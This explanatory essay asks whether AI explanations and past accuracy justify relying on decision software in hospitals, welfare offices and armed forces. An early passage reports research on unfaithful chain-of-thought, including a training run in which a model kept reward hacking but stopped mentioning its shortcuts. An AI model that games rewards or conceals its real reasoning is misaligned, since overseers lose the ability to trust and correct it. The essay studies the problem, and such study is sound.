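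An omission like this could mislead a hospital. Suppose a referral letter suggests pneumonia, and the software bases its diagnosis on the letter but cites only features of the X-ray. The radiologist would mistake that diagnosis for an independent second opinion.

Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge a warning from other researchers that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model may therefore depend on its written steps when it calculates an unusual drug dose, but write steps that don't affect its answer when it recognises a common rash. A doctor reading the two explanations could not easily tell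 which one the model had relied on.

Developers can make the problem worse by training a model to produce more acceptable reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that indicate such shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

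In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run did not involve medical or government software, but it suggests a risk for any buyer who asks a vendor to train objectionable reasons out of a system's explanations, because those reasons may disappear from the text and still affect the decisions.

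Researchers often overlook the risk that a model's written reasoning does not match its computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and checked its results for high-stakes fields. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or the safety argument depended on the written steps being a true account of the model's computation.

### When a faithful explanation goes unheeded

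An explanation may not help even when it correctly shows that the model's reason is bad. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Unaided, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps accompanied its predictions.

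The researchers had also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not reverse the loss, although they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The maps showed only locations, so to catch the error a clinician had to notice that the bright areas lay outside the lungs, and preferably work out that the model was using the bones to estimate age.

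### Explanations as persuasion

Written explanations are easier to understand than heat maps and seem more persuasive. In the first part of the skin study, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The participants' overall accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

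| What lay people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence figure only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar past cases | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The forms of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when the AI was wrong. The written explanations rarely described features missing from the image, but they often relied on ambiguous ones. For example, when the classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, the written explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

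Whether such an explanation raises average accuracy depends on how often the machine is right. If an explanation adds *g* points when the machine is right and costs *l* points when it is wrong, and the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, the net effect is

*ag* − (1 − *a*)*l*,

which is positive when *a* > *l*/(*g* + *l*). Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanations added 4.8 points and cost 6.5, so they would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. It was right 83% of the time. This assumes that the two effects stay the same as the machine's accuracy changes, which nobody has tested here.

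*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern among 257 medical students in Wuhan. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, dividing 100 points among the drugs and then revising the division after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the advice with or without an explanation, and measured accuracy as the share of points on the correct drug. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. Because the advice was right 73% of the time, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points overall.

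The two groups of students given explanations averaged 72.1% and 70.4%, and the two without averaged 68.1% and 67.7%. All four averages were below the 73.4% that GPT-4o scored alone, so even the students with explanations would have done slightly better by copying its answers. If explanations had helped students tell good advice from bad, the students could have outscored GPT-4o. Explanations seem to have worked mainly by persuading students to follow a model that was more accurate than they were.

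This kind of persuasion raises average accuracy but weakens the review meant to catch errors. When students started with the right answer and the machine was wrong, those who saw no explanation kept 35.7% of their points on the correct drug, while those who saw an explanation kept 21.3%.

Adding probabilities did not solve this. Half of the students saw advice such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A" instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the others. Khanna and colleagues conclude that a convincing explanation gives people false certainty about advice that was presented as uncertain. Explanations removed much, but not all, of the protection that the probabilities gave. When wrong advice came with an explanation, students who saw probabilities still put 11.6% of their points on the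 right drug, compared with 7.3% for students who saw one recommendation.

### Whether expertise protects doctors

In the second part of the skin study, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. A bare prediction helped most (25.8 points) and a written explanation least (17.7), although that difference was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them.

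Columbia DBMI describes this resilience as a firewall that comes from clinical experience. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because physicians who were correct roughly one time in nine had little accuracy to lose. The comparison with medical students, who appeared more deferential on the same task, has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, a definition that also fits a doctor who rejected the AI's diagnosis and gave a different wrong one.

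Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without any AI (0.08), which could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient to a specialist. When physicians saw the AI's answer and written explanation before judging for themselves, rather than after, the share counted as deferential rose by 19 points, though final accuracy was about the same in either order.

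The best evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from an experiment with 101 American radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from descriptions and scans. Those shown step-by-step reasoning did 12.2 points better than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points better than those shown the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

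Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists judging better whether the advice was right. However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 80%, so these radiologists received better advice as well as a fuller explanation. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although that comparison excluded the cases where the format had made the most difference.

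The radiologists' responses to wrong advice also count against the proposed explanation, because step-by-step reasoning did not make them better at rejecting errors. They followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time with the plain diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct.

The list of five diagnoses did worse, although it resembles the differential diagnosis that doctors draw up themselves. Doctors followed its first suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop looking for diagnoses that are not on it.

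### Knowledge that only the person has

A reviewer may have relevant information that the software lacks. For example, a caseworker who has spoken to a claimant may know that a large bank deposit was a loan from the claimant's sister. Seeing the software's reasoning could help the caseworker notice that it doesn't account for the loan, or it could distract the caseworker from that omission.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people recruited online, who acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI lacked this rating. Participants made their own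 decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning, and decided again.

When participants had the extra rating, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, compared with 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long. Part of that gap may reflect a higher starting point, since seeing the reasoning had slightly helped participants when they and the AI had the same information. The increased agreement is harder to dismiss, because participants knew exactly what the AI was missing.

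The effect is small, and the participants were not professionals deciding real cases. Still, the design ruled out two common explanations for automation bias, since participants had already committed to an answer and knew about the gap in the AI's information. Telling caseworkers what information their software lacks may therefore not be enough to make them give their own knowledge full weight.

### Interpretable models or proven results

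In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, organisations should use models that people can follow directly rather than rely on added explanations of opaque ones. She reasons that an added explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because it would then be a complete model itself and nobody would need the opaque one. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which.

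Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. A short list of rules is about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else. A defendant can see which rule applied, correct a mistaken record, or object to the use of his age and sex.

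The example uses a few recorded facts about each person, as a benefit-fraud model might. Scans and free text are harder. Barez and colleagues describe language models built with far fewer internal connections, which are easier to trace but perform worse. They would have to be impractically large to match ordinary models.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London responds to demands for explanation by noting that medicine already relies on treatments whose workings are not understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and lithium helped patients with bipolar disorder although its mechanism was unclear. Evidence that the drugs worked justified prescribing them. Theories about mechanisms have often supported treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London concludes that preferring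 an explainable system to a more accurate one can injure patients, and that regulators should demand careful testing of accuracy rather than explanations.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Aspirin has the same active ingredient every year, whereas a developer may retrain a model within weeks, so the evidence for one version may not apply to the next. London's argument also fits less well when people can't judge a decision by its results alone. A correct fraud flag, for example, can still rest on an unlawful ground, which is one reason the law sometimes gives people a right to an explanation.

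The experiments are evidence against a common compromise, in which an organisation keeps an opaque model, attaches an explanation and expects the reviewer to catch the errors. They support Rudin's objection to added explanations and London's doubt that explanations should take priority over accuracy. But none of the experiments gave people a model that was interpretable by design. Jabbour's clinicians saw bones highlighted in colour, and might have rejected a plain rule that anyone over 80 has pneumonia.

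Seeing how a model works may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with help from simple models. People who could see how a model worked predicted its output better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Clinicians checking a rule against their own training may do better than lay people checking a price formula, but no experiment described here compares the two.

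London's position also needs evidence that a system which did well in testing will do well in another hospital or on next year's patients. These experiments do not provide it, because they measured how people respond to explanations.

An organisation can sometimes choose between an interpretable model and an opaque one by testing both on its own task. A welfare office can fit a short list of rules and a neural network to the same past claims, then compare their errors on claims that neither has processed. If the rules are as accurate, the office loses nothing by using them, and its caseworkers and claimants can see the grounds for each flag. If a hospital runs the same comparison on mammograms and the interpretable model misses more cancers, using that model would harm patients, and London's argument is stronger.

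## Testing a machine by its results alone

A hospital, agency or army that cannot follow a system's reasoning can still count how often the system's recommendations were right. London, who argues for putting accuracy before explanation, assumes that such a count can be enough to justify reliance. Whether it is enough depends on how many cases it covers, how closely they resemble the next case, and whether anyone found out what the right answer was in each.

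### The argument from reliability

Philosophers who defend this approach call it computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, proposed it for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medical AI. One of their examples is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, medical staff who do not follow the calculation are still justified in believing that a dose is right if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

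Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace this evidence. Software that explains an opaque system is itself a program whose workings a doctor cannot follow, so she still needs a reason to believe its explanation.

They accept four kinds of evidence: the system's record, comparisons of its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an accident of the model's assumptions, and the judgment of experts in the field, who can assess the other three. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adds that a reliable system is one that would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases if they arose. Past results are evidence of that tendency but do not guarantee it.

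Durán illustrates the difference with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, and Durán puts the network's accuracy at about 95%. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that it had not memorised the photographs. Durán argues that the network's accuracy still doesn't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because facial features alone are no basis for that belief. He also wonders whether the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. More testing could settle that question, but it could not answer his objection to judging criminality from facial features alone.

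People who are justified in believing a machine's result still have to decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. Two doctors could accept its estimate and both want to be safe, yet choose differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

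Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and time but not in others. They imagine one that has learned to suspect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still overstates the severity of these patients' cancers, and some have unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to see because once a surgeon removes a tumour, nobody can find out whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. Durán and Jongsma had already conceded that reliability can vary by place, noting that a cancer program called Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

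### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has handled *n* independent cases without an error, and its true error rate is *p*. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting new keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

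If a system makes no errors in 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, and at that rate an agency that decides a million claims a year could still make 100 errors annually. A single error in *n* cases raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so a system with one error in 300 cases could have a true error rate of 1.6%.

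The bound is the highest plausible error rate given the record, not the most likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such deliberately cautious figures in later decisions can backfire. Suppose a new system has handled 300 cases without an error, and the existing method is known to be wrong 0.8% of the time. An official who treats the 1% bound as the new system's error rate will keep the old method. Yet if she considered every error rate equally likely before the test, she should now put the chance that the new system is better at about 91%. The article recommends using all available information and stating the full range of uncertainty.

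### What weakens the bound

The formula assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the tested ones. Suppose 60 of 30,000 clean cases involved pregnant patients. The bound is then 0.01% for patients in general but about 5% for pregnant patients. If none had been pregnant, the record would give no bound for them. A hospital that wants a 1% bound for every group needs 300 clean cases in each, which takes about 150,000 patients for a group that makes up 0.2% of the total.

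Similar cases also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Ten nearly identical benefit claims from tenants of one building may test the software little more than one claim would. If 300 cases consist of 30 such batches, the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

Changed conditions can make old cases irrelevant, as in the factory example, and strictly speaking, a model update resets the count to zero. An office that checks 1,000 cases a week needs 30 weeks to collect 30,000, and the developer may have retrained the system again by then. The office can run the new version on stored cases much faster. This shows whether the update broke something that used to work, provided the developer did not train the new version on those cases. But stored cases can't be used to test how the new version handles a kind of claim that first appeared last month.

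The bound also holds only if somebody would have noticed every error. If follow-up reveals only a share *d* of errors, the bound becomes about 3/(*dn*), so an organisation that discovers half of its errors must double its bound.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical-records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. The model's statistical formula was fairly simple but proprietary, so outsiders had to judge the model mainly by its results.

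Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

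The model raised alerts in 6,971 of those stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of that 12% timely antibiotics. The alerts identified 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, so an alert might have led to earlier treatment for about one in 38 flagged patients.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and it used antibiotic orders as an input. A model can score well on that task by relying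 on the orders of doctors who already suspect sepsis, but a warning helps only if it comes before they suspect it. The Michigan researchers excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate under its own definition but of little use to hospitals.

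In external tests of the first version, AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases at two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

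Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had tuned it this way. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of sepsis definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained the second version on a standard clinical definition called Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues used the same definition to test both versions.

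The second version still performed differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms than it expected. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

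### Silent running and monitoring

A hospital can discover such differences before anyone acts on the software's advice. In silent running, the software processes live cases and stores its recommendations, while staff make decisions as before without seeing them. The hospital later compares the recommendations with what happened to the patients. This is a form of local validation, the testing of a system on cases from the organisation that will use it.

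Silent running can also expose problems in how a hospital works. The second Epic model gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan for this reason, compared with about 10% at Emory. A hospital with a slow laboratory needs to know how many patients the model will leave out.

A hospital can also use the arithmetic that limits a clean record to work out how long a silent run should last. It needs about 300 sepsis cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects 1% of them. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where about 2% of visits involved sepsis, that would take roughly 14,000 visits, or seven weeks. During that time patients get no benefit from the software, and the hospital learns nothing about how its staff will respond to the advice.

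Silent running becomes harder once an organisation depends on a system. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both Epic models silently, but the four health systems needed the alerts for patient care. Staff therefore received the second version's alerts, while the first version ran in the background. This may have made the second version look better than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if both had happened. The proportion of patients with sepsis did not rise after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

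Once a system is in use, someone has to keep comparing its recommendations with outcomes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises hospitals to compare a system's actual performance with the vendor's figures, and to ask vendors about model updates and accuracy for particular groups of patients.

Detecting a rise in a system's error rate can take hundreds of checked cases. Suppose a system is normally wrong 2% of the time, and an office checks 400 decisions and investigates the software if it finds 14 or more errors. If the error rate has doubled to 4%, the office will notice about 73% of the time. If the rate hasn't changed, the office will start a needless investigation about 3% of the time. If it checked only 50 decisions, it would expect one error normally and two after the doubling, a difference that chance could easily produce.

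### How much each setting learns about its errors

Medicine usually gets more feedback than government or defence, but doctors' decisions affect which outcomes are recorded. Wong and colleagues could count sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If both the doctor and the model missed a patient's sepsis, the study recorded neither the sepsis nor the error.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem: an organisation learns the truth only about cases that earlier decisions selected. It is more severe in an agency that investigates only the claims its software flags. Suppose the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and investigators find fraud in 300 of them. The agency's records look the same whether the software finds most of the fraud or misses most of it:

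| | If 1% of unflagged claims are fraudulent | If 10% of unflagged claims are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud found among 1,000 flagged claims | 300 | 300 |
| Fraud missed among 9,000 unflagged claims | 90 | 900 |
| Share of all fraud that the software finds | 77% | 25% |

Retraining the software on the investigated claims would not help, because they contain no examples of the fraud it overlooks. The agency could instead investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. Among 300 such claims, it would expect to find about three frauds in the first situation and 30 in the second. If it found none, it could use the 3/*n* rule to estimate that the fraud rate among unflagged claims was below about 1%. However, most of the people it investigated would have done nothing wrong.

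Armed forces have the least evidence to learn from. Few strikes closely resemble one another, and staff often cannot confirm what a strike hit. Suppose an army has made 60 strikes on a system's recommendation and knows of no misidentified target. If its damage assessments would reveal only half of such mistakes, the true rate of misidentification could still be about 10%. Exercises supply more cases, but the people playing the enemy may not behave as a real enemy would.

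An enemy also reacts to the system. If the software is good at recognising missile launchers, the other side has a reason to build decoys and disguise the real ones. The software's success may therefore mean that its past record no longer applies, which is less of a problem with X-rays.

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College Press monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is least helpful as a guide when a system produces plans or predicts the enemy's intentions. If software labels an object as a tank, an operator can check the sensor data. A plan is harder to judge, even afterwards, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. Ten successful operations are therefore weaker evidence about planning software than ten biopsies are about screening software.

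### Testing advice that has no known answer

Language models often give advice on questions where no later event will show whether the advice was right. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose a test for such advice in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*. Their reliance certificate records whether a model keeps its preference between two options when someone repeats or varies the question. It sorts recommendations into four categories of warrant, meaning how widely a recommendation holds. The examples below concern whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

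| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the preference reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | Ask the same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | Swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| T2 | The situation becomes more specific | Ask about engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The situation becomes broader, or shifts to a related one | Ask about high-school students | Basic Warrant |

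A recommendation fails a tier if it reverses even once, and the first tier it fails determines its category. One that passes all four tiers gets Strong Warrant. A second language model writes the variations, so the process can run automatically.

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc checked whether the certificates behave as a good measure should. Experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions, ten for each category, before any model answered them. For five of the six models, the certificates rose in the expected order, and the rise was statistically significant. They exactly matched the experts' category 30% of the time for the weakest model, GPT-4.1 nano, and 60% for the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whenever the experts had named a better option and a model's certificate was above No Warrant, the model had chosen that option.

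The researchers also asked seven models 100 everyday questions and put each question to at least 20 people. People agreed more on the questions where the models' certificates were stronger, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 for six models. The correlation for the seventh, the small Llama 3.1 8B, was 0.15 and not statistically significant.

Certificates also gave information that the models' stated confidence did not. The researchers asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Two models gave answers with a stated confidence of 100%, but both changed their answers when asked again.

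The evidence that certificates track correct answers is thinner, because it comes from the 40 expert questions, and agreement among members of the public does not show that an answer is correct. Repeating a question exposes errors that vary from one answer to the next, but a model with a fixed bias gives the same wrong answer every time. A model biased against claimants from one district might recommend investigating them however a caseworker phrases the question, and so earn Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for every recommendation. They suggest first trying each model on varied questions and looking for certificates that hardly vary. That would expose a model that rarely changes its answers on any subject, but could miss one whose bias is limited to a particular district.

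The researchers also used few variations, only eight at T2. If those eight were a random sample of the reasonable ways to make a question more specific, and the preference held in all of them, it could still reverse in up to 31% of the rest.

A failed tier may be more useful to a decision-maker than a passed one. Suppose a planning model recommends the northern route for a convoy, but switches to the southern one when the question specifies heavy vehicles. The staff then know to check whether the convoy includes heavy vehicles before they accept the advice. Vardi and Sedoc leave open whether people make better decisions with certificates than without them. This is hard to test because certificates are meant for decisions that nobody can mark right or wrong.

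## Clinical diagnosis

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells her family doctor that she has felt tired for two months. The doctor asks about her diet, medicines and any bleeding, examines her and orders a blood test, which shows that she lacks iron. The doctor uses this result and her history to list possible causes: a poor diet, poor absorption, a stomach ulcer, or a bowel tumour that bleeds slowly. The tumour is unlikely but dangerous, so the doctor refers her for a colonoscopy, in which a specialist examines the bowel with a camera. The specialist removes a small growth, a pathologist examines it, and the woman and her doctor decide on treatment. Three months later another blood test shows whether her iron has recovered, and if it hasn't, the doctor reconsiders the other possible causes.

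Software can enter this sequence in four places. It can sort the queue, ranking the woman's referral among several hundred others. It can give a second opinion on what a doctor is already looking at, or a first opinion before the doctor has formed one. It can also close normal cases, for instance by clearing her routine mammogram without a doctor seeing it.

| Where the software enters | What the doctor still sees | An error that can pass | Who would notice |
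|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the queue | Every case, but some of them later or with fewer colleagues checking | A serious case waits, or gets one reader instead of two | The doctor who eventually opens the file, or the patient if she gets worse |
| Second opinion | The whole case | Doctor and software both miss the disease, or the doctor gives up a right answer | Another doctor, if someone orders a further test |
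| First opinion | The whole case, but with the software's answer already in mind | A plausible wrong diagnosis steers the questions and tests that follow | The doctor, if a finding doesn't fit; otherwise whoever sees the treatment fail |
| Closing normal cases | Only the cases that the software does not clear | A disease in a cleared case | Usually nobody, until symptoms appear or the next screening |

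### Sorting the queue

The best evidence on using AI to sort scans comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so a doctor still looked at every scan.

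Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and gave radiologists 44% less reading to do. A single reader might miss cancers that a second would have caught, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 82 cancers against 93.

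AusDoc's headline presents this as a 12% cut, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that a screening programme can save a lot of radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, but much weaker evidence that it will miss fewer.

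Screening with AI also had higher sensitivity, finding 80.5% of the cancers detected at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% without AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivities and the numbers of interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is about 76 more cancers found with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years.

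Some of the remaining 65 or so cancers would probably have surfaced later, and those women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, which would mean the women were treated unnecessarily. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which fits either explanation. If AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round, so that round would help show which explanation accounts for more of the extra cancers.

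MASAI did not test sorting by urgency, which carries a different risk. If software ranks the tired woman's referral low because nobody recorded any bleeding, she may wait for months while the specialist sees the patients ranked above her. The specialist can't discover the mistake until they reach her file. A clinic can limit the harm by setting a maximum wait for every patient.

### A second opinion during colonoscopy

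During a colonoscopy, the specialist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Detection software analyses the same live video and marks possible growths on the screen. The specialist can dismiss a false alarm by looking more closely, but growths that both the specialist and the software miss stay in the bowel. A pathologist can tell whether a removed growth was an adenoma, but not what the specialist left behind. Researchers therefore compare adenoma detection rates, the share of colonoscopies in which the specialist finds at least one adenoma.

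*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. At 42 facilities that received a detection device called GI Genius, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At 97 facilities without the device, it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. If the device facilities would otherwise have followed the same trend, the device added about 4.9 percentage points, or about one more patient with a detected adenoma per 20 colonoscopies.

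Doctors with weak records improved too. Of those whose detection rate had been below 40%, 55% reached 40% after the device arrived. At facilities without the device, 20% of the weak performers also reached 40%, as people with unusually poor results often improve anyway.

ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) describes a German trial in which researchers randomly assigned patients at private practices to colonoscopy with or without a program called EndoMind, and analysed 914 of them. The detection rate was 34.5% with the program and 32.9% without it, which was not a significant gain. All ten examiners had performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, so perhaps experts do not need the help.

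The American study gives little support for that conclusion, because the benefit there did not vary with years since qualifying. The German trial was also small. A trial would need about 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the American one. The 95% confidence interval for the German result, calculated from the published rates, runs from 4.5 points worse to 7.7 points better. That range includes the American gain, so the two results are compatible, although the programs differed and one may be better than the other.

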